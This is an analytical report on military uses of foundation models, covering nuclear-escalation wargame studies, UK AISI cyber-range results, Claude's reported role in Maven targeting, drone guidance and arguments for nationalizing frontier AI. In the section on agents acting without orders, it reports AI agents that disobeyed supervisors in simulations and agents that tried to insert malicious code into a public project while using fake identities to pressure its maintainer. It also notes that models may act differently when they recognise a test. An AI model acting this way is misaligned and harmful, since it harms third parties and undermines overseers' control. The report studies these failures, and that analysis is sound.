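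Small changes to a model's instructions can affect its decisions as much as the language does, and an American headquarters will write such instructions even though it is unlikely to ask for advice in Japanese. When Touchent told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write all its analysis in English, its launch rate with Alpha ahead rose from 40 to 93 per cent. When the same English prompt asked for the analysis in Japanese, the rate was 37 per cent. In Jensen and colleagues' test, adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike raised the share of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and about 4 points for two other models. The other five models showed no significant change.

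A fixed list of options can also force a model to give an answer it would not otherwise give. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 19 per cent of answers on escalation, and mostly proposed combinations of the listed options instead, such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

Models may also behave differently when the prompt indicates that nothing real is at stake. Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game because several models refuse to answer direct questions about a nuclear strike. A model that launches in the game might therefore refuse in a real crisis. A model may also act more cautiously than it would in normal use if the prompt resembles a safety test. The model's choice alone does not show which of these happened.

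Simulated leaders also lack a president's advisers who argue, allies who telephone and officers who may question an order, and they have no personal fear of dying. Payne thinks that fear helped Kennedy and Khrushchev step back in 1962. People may also be more reckless in a game than in life. Drinkall cites a hypothesis that abstract, computer-assisted wargames produce more escalation, including nuclear use, because players don't see the human suffering. If so, some of the escalation in these studies comes from the format and would also appear with human players.

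Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A language model is therefore more likely to influence the options leaders see than to order a strike. None of these tests measures how leaders respond to such advice. The tests are useful for comparing models under identical conditions and for exposing failures that an army should look for in its own system, with its own instructions. They cannot show how likely a model is to recommend a nuclear strike in a war.

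### Whether newer models escalate less

Models have not clearly become more restrained over time. Rivera's result for GPT-4-Base suggests that training on human feedback helps, and nearly every commercial model now gets some. But Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that tested 12 later models, including Claude 3.5 and OpenAI's o1, in simulations. It found similar dangers, which better reasoning did not reduce.

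Results for three successive versions of Claude Sonnet show how hard it is to compare generations. Version 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games against other models and itself. Version 4.5 never chose nuclear use in answering Jensen and colleagues' questions. Version 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of Touchent's English runs in which the two sides were level. Each version took a different test, so the figures reflect the tests more than Anthropic's progress. Payne lists tracking behaviour across generations as future work.

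*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) placed eight somewhat newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a game about coercion between allies over Greenland. Like the older models, all eight escalated more under pressure, in this case from a prompt that primed them to think about coercion. None of the crisis studies tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Mythos 5, so the studies' results may not hold for the most capable systems now in use.

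### Agents that act without orders

A model's bad advice does harm only if someone follows it, but an agent with access to tools can do harm by itself. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, models sometimes disobeyed their supervisor and launched nuclear strikes. Until 2026, most evidence of this kind came from simulations.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), some agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer to accept the code.

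AISI's October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, examined why Claude Mythos 5 pursued the attack and what the case means for human oversight. AISI calls it a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software other people rely on.

Anthropic investigated a separate set of incidents involving its own models and found two recurring problems: recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task, and biased reasoning, in which Claude dismissed or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. The second problem matters for every simulation described above, because a model can mistake the real world for a test and behave as if nobody could get hurt. Researchers also worry that models behave well in tests because they recognise them as tests.

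Other developers' models have the same problem. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A more capable agent can find more ways to reach a goal, including ways its user would have forbidden.

AISI gave the agents in its July test open internet access and switched off some of their safety filters, so the result does not show how an ordinary office assistant would behave. It is more relevant to a military cyber unit, which would probably want some of the same filters off so that the model would carry out attacks. Even if an agent had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding its orders on each task, there would be about a 63 per cent chance of it doing so at least once in 1,000 independent tasks.

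Narrow systems mostly lack this risk, since a detector cannot invent a false identity and write to a stranger. The danger comes from combining general capabilities with access, and it can arise without an enemy or a backdoor.

### The missing comparison

None of the studies described here tested a narrow system and a foundation model on the same military decision. Drinkall, Payne, Touchent, and Jensen and colleagues compare language models only with one another. Their results show that some language models are more dangerous than others in a given test, but not that foundation models are more dangerous than narrow systems.

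The comparison with narrow military systems is hard to set up, because most of them do not decide whether to threaten, attack or negotiate. A detector reports vehicles, and a commander makes those decisions. A fair test would therefore compare two groups of officers working through the same crisis, one with narrow tools, such as a detector and a list of protected sites, and the other with those tools and a general model. Researchers could then count the unlawful strikes, missed threats and escalations in each group. Jensen and colleagues call for two parts of this work: collecting experts' answers to the same scenarios and studying people as they work with models.

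A general model might be less dangerous than a narrow program when making decisions that either could make. In Touchent's game, a launch always wins, so a program trained only to win would launch every time. Claude Opus 4.6 did not launch in any of the 60 English runs in which Alpha was level or ahead, although its instructions never mentioned the people who would die. It may have learned from human writing a reason for restraint that was not part of the game's score. A narrow program would have that reason only if its designers thought to include it. But GPT-5.2 launched in nearly every run, so an army could not assume that a general model would be more restrained than a narrow program.

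## What military benefit foundation models have shown in practice

American forces adopted general models without waiting for researchers to compare them with narrow tools. In one week of September 2026, more than two million people used the Pentagon's AI platform, and by then a commercial model had reportedly helped to pick targets in a war. The evidence that these models brought much military benefit varies widely in quality. User numbers are easy to find but are weak evidence of benefit. Accounts of military operations are more relevant, but most of the details come from unnamed people. The best evidence comes from hacking tests in which an outside body set the goal beforehand and recorded how often a model reached it and at what cost.

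### Contracts and users

The Pentagon did not specify the missions when it awarded contracts to four AI companies in July 2025 (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to ‘Support US Warfighters’* reported that the models would run on existing military platforms, including the Maven Smart System, which later played a large part in the war with Iran.

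The Intercept, a US news outlet, sued for the records and obtained over 400 pages. According to its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting" and automated decision-making. They also agreed to brief officials on how well their models performed, join them in tabletop exercises and forecast the risks of future models. In return, the department could give them briefings on military missions and sets of test questions based on military tasks. A February 2026 amendment lets OpenAI's engineers work inside combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations.

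The Intercept (2026) separately reported that some of the documents included a request to OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the department replied that these were drafts and that the final contract had no such clause. The records are good evidence of what the Pentagon hoped to get from the companies. Scores on the test questions could in principle show what it got, but none are public.

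GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. It grew from 80,000 users to 1.5 million in its first six months (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). Constantin calls the 1.5 million "daily" users, which is probably too strong, since Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, gives the same number simply as workers who use the platform. The platform had almost 1.7 million users in July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*) and more than two million in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). About half a million people were "power users" by then (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*).

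Most of this is office work. ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on the platform at the end of August. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that both are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data, and that the military version of ChatGPT is for document-heavy planning, policy, logistics and administration, with filling out travel forms as one suggested use.

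The May 2026 agreements cover the separate networks used for classified work. The Straits Times' *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies* (2026) lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, while the department's own announcement gives the total as eight. Some of these companies mainly supply chips or cloud computing, so there are fewer competing models than companies. The agreements give classified users more choice, but they only permit deployment and contain no information about how well the products work.

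### Why use is weak evidence of effect

GenAI.mil's two million weekly users may find the platform helpful, but they may also be using it because their superiors want them to. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, has encouraged its use, and Hale describes officials boasting that they write reports to Congress with it. If a report takes an afternoon instead of a week but members of Congress learn less from it, the department gains very little, even if the user is satisfied.

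The Pentagon has few people assigned to find out whether foundation models have a military benefit. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) summarises an October report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. In February 2026 the Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts. By April, it had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its plan. Owen Daniels of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI should mean the same thing as effective AI, because the testing that controls risk also shows whether a system does its job.

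There are a few figures for time saved. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said in November 2026 that an agent built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division had cut one cyber task from 100 hours to 15. A second agent, built for the White House's World Cup task force, cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*.

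These gains would still be large if officers had to check each report. With five minutes of checking, a 90-second report would take six and a half minutes, and the saving would fall from about 92 per cent to about 67 per cent. But Hetrick's job is to spread these tools, and the figures do not include error rates. Some of the saving might also have come from a better electronic form without a language model, so a fair comparison for an office task like this one would have to include such a form.

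Besides saving time, a model might combine sources to produce an assessment that none of them contains. Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom gave a hypothetical example in which a model reads maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment records and deployment plans, then predicts which units will be unready within 60 days. That prediction would be useful to an enemy as well as a commander, so Lee wants the military to protect the conclusions that AI draws as carefully as the data it reads.

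### From Project Maven to Iran

Project Maven began with the narrow purpose of finding possible militant hideouts in drone video. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the company Palantir turned it into the Maven Smart System, which combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. The system can identify the friendly unit best placed to strike a target, and suggest a weapon and a direction of attack.

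Anthropic's Claude was added to the system in late 2024. Commanders could then ask for lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and have the system rank the targets by importance. After a strike, the system could read the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

It is hard to tell how much of Maven's value comes from Claude. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, called Maven "revolutionary" because commanders can find a target, plan a strike and order it from one system instead of consulting eight or nine. Connecting databases is mostly ordinary software engineering. Claude more likely contributes by reading text and answering questions in plain English.

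The best-known figure for staff saved by Maven also predates Claude. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps had used Maven to match the targeting output of the 2003 Iraq invasion with about 20 people instead of about 2,000. The gain is large, even allowing for the difference between exercises and war. But it came from narrow image recognition, shared data and new procedures, and no similar figure exists for what Claude added.

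**Venezuela.** On 3 January 2026, American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that they had used Claude, which in February was still the only model on the military's classified systems. The Pentagon said that an Anthropic executive raised concerns afterwards, which Anthropic denied. The public does not know whether Claude helped to plan the raid, translated intercepts or summarised background reading, or whether it contributed to the operation's success.

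**Iran.** The air campaign that began on 28 February 2026 offers more detail, though officials have confirmed only part of it.

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Maven helped to identify priority targets and choose weapons | Senior US officials |
| AI tools sifted vast amounts of data in seconds | Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of the campaign, who named no model |
| US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days | The White House |
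| Claude was working inside Maven during the campaign | Unnamed sources in several news reports |
| The system suggested hundreds of targets, located them and ranked them | Press reports based largely on unnamed sources |

The claim about Claude is probably true, because several newsrooms reported it separately, though some of their sources may be the same people. The News International's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) carries a Washington Post story that cites three people familiar with Maven. Responsible Statecraft, a foreign-policy magazine, cites Bloomberg's sources, and *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026) cites the Wall Street Journal. The Pentagon had not explained exactly how it was using Claude when George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) appeared in early March.

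The figure most often offered as proof of AI's value, 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, is a poor measure of what a language model contributes. Planners could have prepared much of the first day's list long before the war, and the pace of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are ready. Over the following 37 days, the average fell to about 324 targets a day. American-led forces struck hundreds of targets without language models on the first day of heavy bombing in Iraq in 2003. Experts cited by The Decoder, an AI news site, warned that AI shortens strike planning from weeks to minutes. That is plausible for some parts of planning, but nobody has published a comparison of the same staff doing the same work with and without Claude.

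There is also no public measure of accuracy. On the first day of the war, an American cruise missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. According to Klare, a preliminary American assessment found that intelligence maps still did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had become a school. It had gone onto an AI-generated target list without enough human supervision. Officials told the New York Times that the likely cause was human error, not new technology. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he did not know whether the military had used his company's tools in the strike.

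Supporters of general models hope that a system able to read widely would notice this kind of mistake. Either Claude reviewed that target and missed the error, or the military was using Claude for something else when it might have caught the error. Neither possibility is evidence that Claude made targeting safer.

The military kept using Claude after the Pentagon ordered staff to drop it during a dispute over limits on its use. The Post's sources said this would continue until a replacement was ready. This is better evidence of Claude's usefulness than a user count, because officers had a strong reason to stop and apparently thought they could not. Still, the military probably kept it both because it was excellent and because removing it in the middle of a war would have been disruptive.

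### Cyber operations

Hacking is easier to measure than bombing because a tester can build a network, set a goal, and see whether the attacker reaches it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did this in April 2026 with a small, weakly defended simulated company network. AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and finishing an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

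AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, called Zero Energy, with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The network had stronger protections and no deliberately planted way in. To succeed, a model had to gain control of the part that held a fictional company's research. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed. On 1 December, AISI announced that two had succeeded.

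| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest successful run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. No human helped, and the models did original security research during the runs. An unrelated fault ended a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra early. The times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), and the run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

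Twelve successes in a row are good evidence that a model's true success rate is above roughly 78 per cent under the conditions of the test, but they do not prove that it always succeeds. A model with a 78 per cent success rate would still have about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding all 12 times. At a wage of $100 an hour, $168 would pay a human specialist for less than two hours.

Several of those conditions made the task easier. The models ran without the safeguards that normally stop them from assisting attacks. The network had automatic protection, but no people or AI systems were watching for and responding to intruders. One built-in Windows defence was off, and the software lacked the latest updates. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, though they still had no passwords.

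Other test conditions probably made the models look less capable than they are. The models had no internet access and no human expert to guide them, and AISI thinks that larger budgets or better supporting software could improve performance. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI describing the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". Zero Energy also lacked the old machines and careless users that help attackers in a real company, though a real company may also have cloud services that the test left out.

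The NCSC responded to the result with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could get into some British company networks by themselves.

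Detection matters a great deal to a military because one alarm can end an operation. A spy agency, for example, may want to stay inside a foreign network for years. Zero Energy tested whether a model could get in, which is only the first part of that job. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a skilled human team, which is the comparison a military cyber unit needs most.

A second evaluator, the security company Irregular, used real software and hardware in its tests. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63 per cent of easy challenges, 30 per cent of medium ones and 39 per cent of hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14, 15 and 17 per cent. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, so the best human specialists may still be able to do work that these models cannot.

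Direct comparisons with people are rare. In an earlier AISI test, GPT-5.5 reverse-engineered an unfamiliar program in 10 minutes and 22 seconds. AISI thought a human expert might need about 12 hours, roughly 70 times as long, according to Digital Today. This is only one task, and the human time is an estimate, but even a large error in that estimate would not erase the gap.

These skills also bear on whether generality matters. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI sees them increasingly as a by-product of general progress in programming and in working without supervision, and less as the result of training a model to hack. Conventional security scanners are useful narrow tools, but they look mainly for weaknesses that someone has already described. The Astra models had to form ideas about an unfamiliar network, test them, and build tools when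 the existing ones failed. It would be surprising if a scanner could do this, but none of the tests included one for comparison.

Intelligence work reportedly already benefits from foundation models. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive American networks, is using Anthropic's Mythos for hacking, according to Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking*. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, citing the Financial Times, reports that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers work at the agency to adapt the model, which could break into networks in China or Iran. It is unclear whether the engineers take part in live operations.

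*Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Hacked the NSA's Most Sensitive Systems 'in Hours'* (2026) describes how the NSA also reportedly tested the model on its own systems and found several weaknesses. All of this rests on press reports, and the results of any real operation are secret. In May, Emil Michael publicly called Mythos a "separate national security moment", even though Anthropic was barred from other Pentagon work at the time. If the reports are right, the NSA's interest is stronger evidence that the model is useful than a clerk's would be, because the agency employs some of the world's most skilled hackers.

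An attacker's advantage from any one model may not last long. Haigh told organisations that openly released models trail the frontier by four to six months, and expects some to match the Astra models during 2027. The defensive benefit lasts longer, because a weakness that the NSA finds and repairs stays repaired when its rivals get the same model.

### Drone guidance and target recognition in Ukraine

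The clearest battlefield figures for narrow AI come from small attack drones in Ukraine. A pilot steers the drone using video from its camera, but jamming or low ground often breaks the radio link in the last few hundred metres before the target. With automatic guidance, the pilot marks the target while the picture is still good. A small program on the drone then tracks the target from frame to frame and steers towards it without the link.

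Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. At 15 per cent, an army needs 6.7 drones on average for each hit, and at 75 per cent it needs 1.3. If, for illustration, a plain drone costs $500 and guidance adds $100, the cost of a hit falls from about $3,300 to $800. At these hit rates, guidance would still save money if it cost several times as much as the drone.

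Bondar's figures are estimates, not results from a controlled trial. The benefit must also vary with the enemy's jamming, since a pilot with a clear signal needs less help. Even so, the figures compare drones with and without the software on the job the army wants done. Nobody has publicly made such a comparison for Claude in Iran. A large language model would be too slow and too big to replace the tracker.

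A hit here means that the drone reached the object the pilot chose. Target recognition, in which software identifies the object, has a weaker record, as Maven's reported trouble with tanks in snow suggests. The Intercept mentions an August 2026 New York Times report on fully autonomous drones that use machine learning and Nvidia chips, but gives no hit rate. A useful rate for such weapons must count wrong targets as well as misses. If 75 of 100 drones strike something but 15 of those hit a bus or a decoy, the success rate is 60 per cent, and hitting a bus with people on it is worse than missing.

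### Which type leads at which task

| Task | Which leads | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Finding weaknesses in computer networks | General models | Strong in tests, thin for real operations |
| Steering a drone through its last seconds | Narrow systems | Fairly strong, from estimates in wartime |
| Summaries, reports and other staff work | General models | Moderate, from large gains that their promoters measured |
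| Recognising vehicles in familiar footage | Probably narrow systems | Moderate, with few direct comparisons |
| Choosing and ranking targets | Unclear | Weak, from official praise and unnamed sources |

General models do best at work that consists of text or code, takes many different steps, and can be delayed by a few minutes or hours with little harm. Narrow systems are better suited to small devices that must make the same kind of judgment many times a second. The two rarely compete for the same job, so an army that bought only one type would have to give up either drone guidance or network attacks, and the evidence gives little reason to do so.

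Choosing targets is harder to place because it mixes both kinds of work. A detector finds a launcher in an image, fusion software matches it with a radar signal, and a language model may read the reports and put the launcher near the top of a list. The Pentagon could find out how much the language model helps. Maven presumably keeps records of who approved which target and when, and some units may work without a language model for a while as they move from Claude to other models. Their speed and mistakes in those weeks would provide a much better comparison than the number of targets struck in Iran.

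## The case that governments will take over frontier AI development

The Pentagon found that it couldn't easily give up Claude. A military in that position has a reason to want control over the company that makes the model. Some writers expect such reasons to lead the government to run frontier AI development itself.

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known prediction of a government takeover in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected some form of US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, starting no earlier than late 2026. In his scenario, the leading labs might "voluntarily" merge into a joint venture with cloud companies and the government. Congress would pay trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. Aschenbrenner says this need not be literal nationalization and compares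 it to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing. But if the government directed the work, the project would amount to hard nationalization, even if private investors kept their shares.

Aschenbrenner's main claim is a prediction rather than a recommendation. The objection that a state project would be dangerous therefore counts against the claim only if it persuades officials.

### Aschenbrenner's reasons

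Much of the argument is about theft. A finished model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies it gets the benefit of what the developer spent. In *Lock Down the Labs*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that stealing the methods for building the next model could be worth as much to China as a computing cluster ten times larger. One security expert estimated that China could probably steal an AGI's weights even after a company's crash programme to improve security, and that only something close to a government project would bring the chance of theft below 10 per cent. The state can vet employees intensively, imprison people who leak secrets and call on the NSA.

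Competition discourages companies from protecting their research from theft on their own. If security measures slow a lab's research by 10 per cent, the lab may fall behind a less careful rival. The country would still be better off with 90 per cent of the progress than with all of it if China copied it.

This is a good argument for government help with security, but a weaker one for a takeover. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimates that protection against the most capable states could take five years of research, and points to a public-private partnership. Government custody doesn't guarantee secrecy. Aschenbrenner's own list of successful espionage includes the theft of 22 million security-clearance files from the US government. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed the Manhattan Project's secrets to Moscow.

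Aschenbrenner also expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, and thinks no democracy would leave such a weapon to a CEO. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. Even Sam Altman of OpenAI said in March 2026 that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, though Futurism reports that he thought this unlikely on the current trajectory.

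The final argument for a government takeover is the race with China. Aschenbrenner thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow for a year in which AI improved itself every week and officials had to decide whether to delay a training run while a rival caught up. A government could pool the West's chips and researchers, defend the data centres and stop other states from building their own superintelligence.

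Aschenbrenner expects Washington to act late and then very fast. In early 2020, Congress went from near-indifference about Covid to spending more than 10 per cent of GDP on it within weeks. After Einstein's letter to Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi got only $6,000 for research, and the full bomb effort did not begin until December 1941. These examples are a good reason not to read too much into a slow start. But expecting late action also makes the prediction hard to test before its deadline, because inaction fits it as well as early action would.

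### The prediction in December 2026

The earliest date in the forecast has arrived, but the latest is two years away.

| What Aschenbrenner expected | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The leading labs merge into a national effort | They remain separate private companies that have signed a voluntary accord with the White House |
| Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power | Congress has passed no law for an AGI project |
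| The core researchers move to a secure government site | They still work for their companies |
| A frightening demonstration changes the mood in Washington | Partly fulfilled, mostly by models that are very good at hacking |

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, is the programme officials most often compare to the Manhattan Project. Federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to its 278 projects, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research in biggest federal science overhaul* (Stan, 2026). But the money is for using AI in fields such as nuclear energy and new materials, not for building a frontier model. Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87 and companies only 19, according to *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

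The Genesis Mission also has far less funding than the Manhattan and Apollo projects had. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* notes that those projects each cost 0.4 per cent of American GDP at their peaks, or about $100 billion a year today. The whole federal commitment to the Genesis Mission is about a twentieth of one year's spending at that rate.

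In October 2026 Trump also set up a Super Intelligence Force, named after his administration's term for AI. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes a task force that coordinates agencies and has 120 days to write a report. Meanwhile, leaders of AI labs have asked for the government to have more power over the labs. At the end of November, Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested that the government should be able to block training runs and releases, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. This would give the government a veto over the labs' work without ownership of the labs.

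One commenter on *How did Leopold do?* (2026), a review of Aschenbrenner's record, said the predicted arms race with China had not appeared, since Chinese labs mostly copied American models. Another reader thought Chinese companies had become much more competitive but saw little sign of an all-out state effort. A third listed the prediction of a government project as "still open", which is correct for now.

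### A Manhattan Project in name

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, officially backed the idea on 19 November 2024. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

The two specific steps it proposed were milder than the name suggests. Congress would let the executive branch sign broad multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority for government orders. These steps would make the government a very large buyer with priority access to supplies, but would not transfer any company or its models to the state.

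In the Obsolete Newsletter, a freelance journalist objected that the US-China Commission was calling for a militarised race on "threadbare evidence". A year later, the commission's first priority was a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*.

### Five routes to a takeover

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicts that the United States would move in stages. The government would first demand information, such as test results and the location of large computing clusters. It would then set conditions on training and release, and later bring selected models into classified facilities with priority access to chips and power. Hard nationalization would become a serious option only if those measures failed or a crisis occurred. The article names four triggers,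 and a financial collapse would be a fifth.

A government might take over frontier AI development after a leap in capability, such as a model that can find unknown software flaws, make biological weapons much easier to build or carry out long research projects by itself. The Cairo Review regards Anthropic's Mythos as an early case, because the company judged the model too dangerous for general release. The government responded by intervening in releases, which suggests that a dangerous model leads first to controls on release. Officials would probably take over only if they thought no private company could safely keep a model, even inside its own data centres.

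Governments might take over frontier AI development because their militaries depend on models whose developers can restrict their use. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir, warned in March 2026 that companies would bring about nationalization if they took people's jobs and also refused the military. The pressure to nationalize is greatest if one company is far ahead. While several firms sell similar models, the Pentagon can change supplier, as it began to do with Claude, much more easily than it can seize one.

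One argument for a takeover is that officials might otherwise learn too late about a major training run, or be unable to evaluate a new model themselves. Compulsory reporting and resident inspectors would solve most of this problem at far lower cost than government ownership. The argument becomes stronger if a company hides a dangerous system from inspectors.

A sudden Chinese lead in AI could produce the panic that Aschenbrenner expects. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the US government created NASA and the Pentagon's advanced research agency within a year, but it hired aerospace companies instead of nationalizing them. A shock can therefore lead to a large state programme while the industry stays private.

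**Financial collapse.** Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, argue that the two companies may never be sustainably profitable because frontier models are expensive to train, lose much of their value within months and face free competitors that are only slightly behind. If investors abandoned the companies, Schneier and Sanders would want the US government to split each in two. The research side would become something like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress. The computing side would be run like a water or electricity utility, with local or regional ownership and regulated charges. They note that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI labs.

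Schneier and Sanders propose this rather than predict it, and they admit the timing is unclear. They would also bring salaries into line with the civil service, so many researchers might leave for Google or another surviving company. Rivals would probably bid for the failed firms. When General Motors went bankrupt in 2009, the US Treasury took about 61 per cent of the reorganised company and sold its last shares in 2013. Government ownership of a rescued AI company might be similarly brief.

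Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that governments will step in as AI becomes important to armies and economies, and say they have seen no credible account of how light regulation could last. Their argument is a strong reason to expect more state involvement, but not necessarily state ownership or command. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for far-reaching political control. That history doesn't show that the current calls are wrong, but it is a reason not to treat them as a forecast.

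### The cost of future training runs

Governments might also take over frontier AI development because nobody else could pay for it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, starts from GPT-4, whose training took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations. If the trend at the time continued, a training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as many, or 2 × 10²⁹. That would require tens of millions of chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, five gigawatts of electricity and a cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars, which is more than any startup or university could raise.

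Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. It would begin with a pilot project, expand if the results were good, absorb the remaining frontier projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Belfield thinks this partnership would be more legitimate and less threatening than a project run by one state or by big technology companies.

The cost argument explains why small developers drop out, but not why Google or Microsoft would. Private investors are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on American AI. Governments would have to step in only if costs grew beyond what those investors could pay, or if investors lost confidence before the technology paid off. Belfield accepts that the case would be weaker if better algorithms made training much cheaper.

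### What AI shares with earlier cases

Frontier AI development resembles the Manhattan Project in that both involve huge plants and fear of a rival. The supply of key inputs is even more concentrated in AI. Belfield counts one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each controlled good used in nuclear programmes. A government could therefore control the AI industry through very few firms.

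When the Manhattan Project began in 1942, nobody was selling atomic energy, so the US Army had no existing industry to displace. AI companies, however, already have shareholders and customers around the world. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

The B-29 bomber, another wartime project Aschenbrenner mentions, may be a better comparison. It cost more to develop than the atomic bomb. Boeing built it in partnership with the military and then drew on its bomber work for the 707 airliner, which supports Aschenbrenner's view that a defence project need not prevent later civilian business. As with integrated circuits later, the government also got what it needed without taking over the company.

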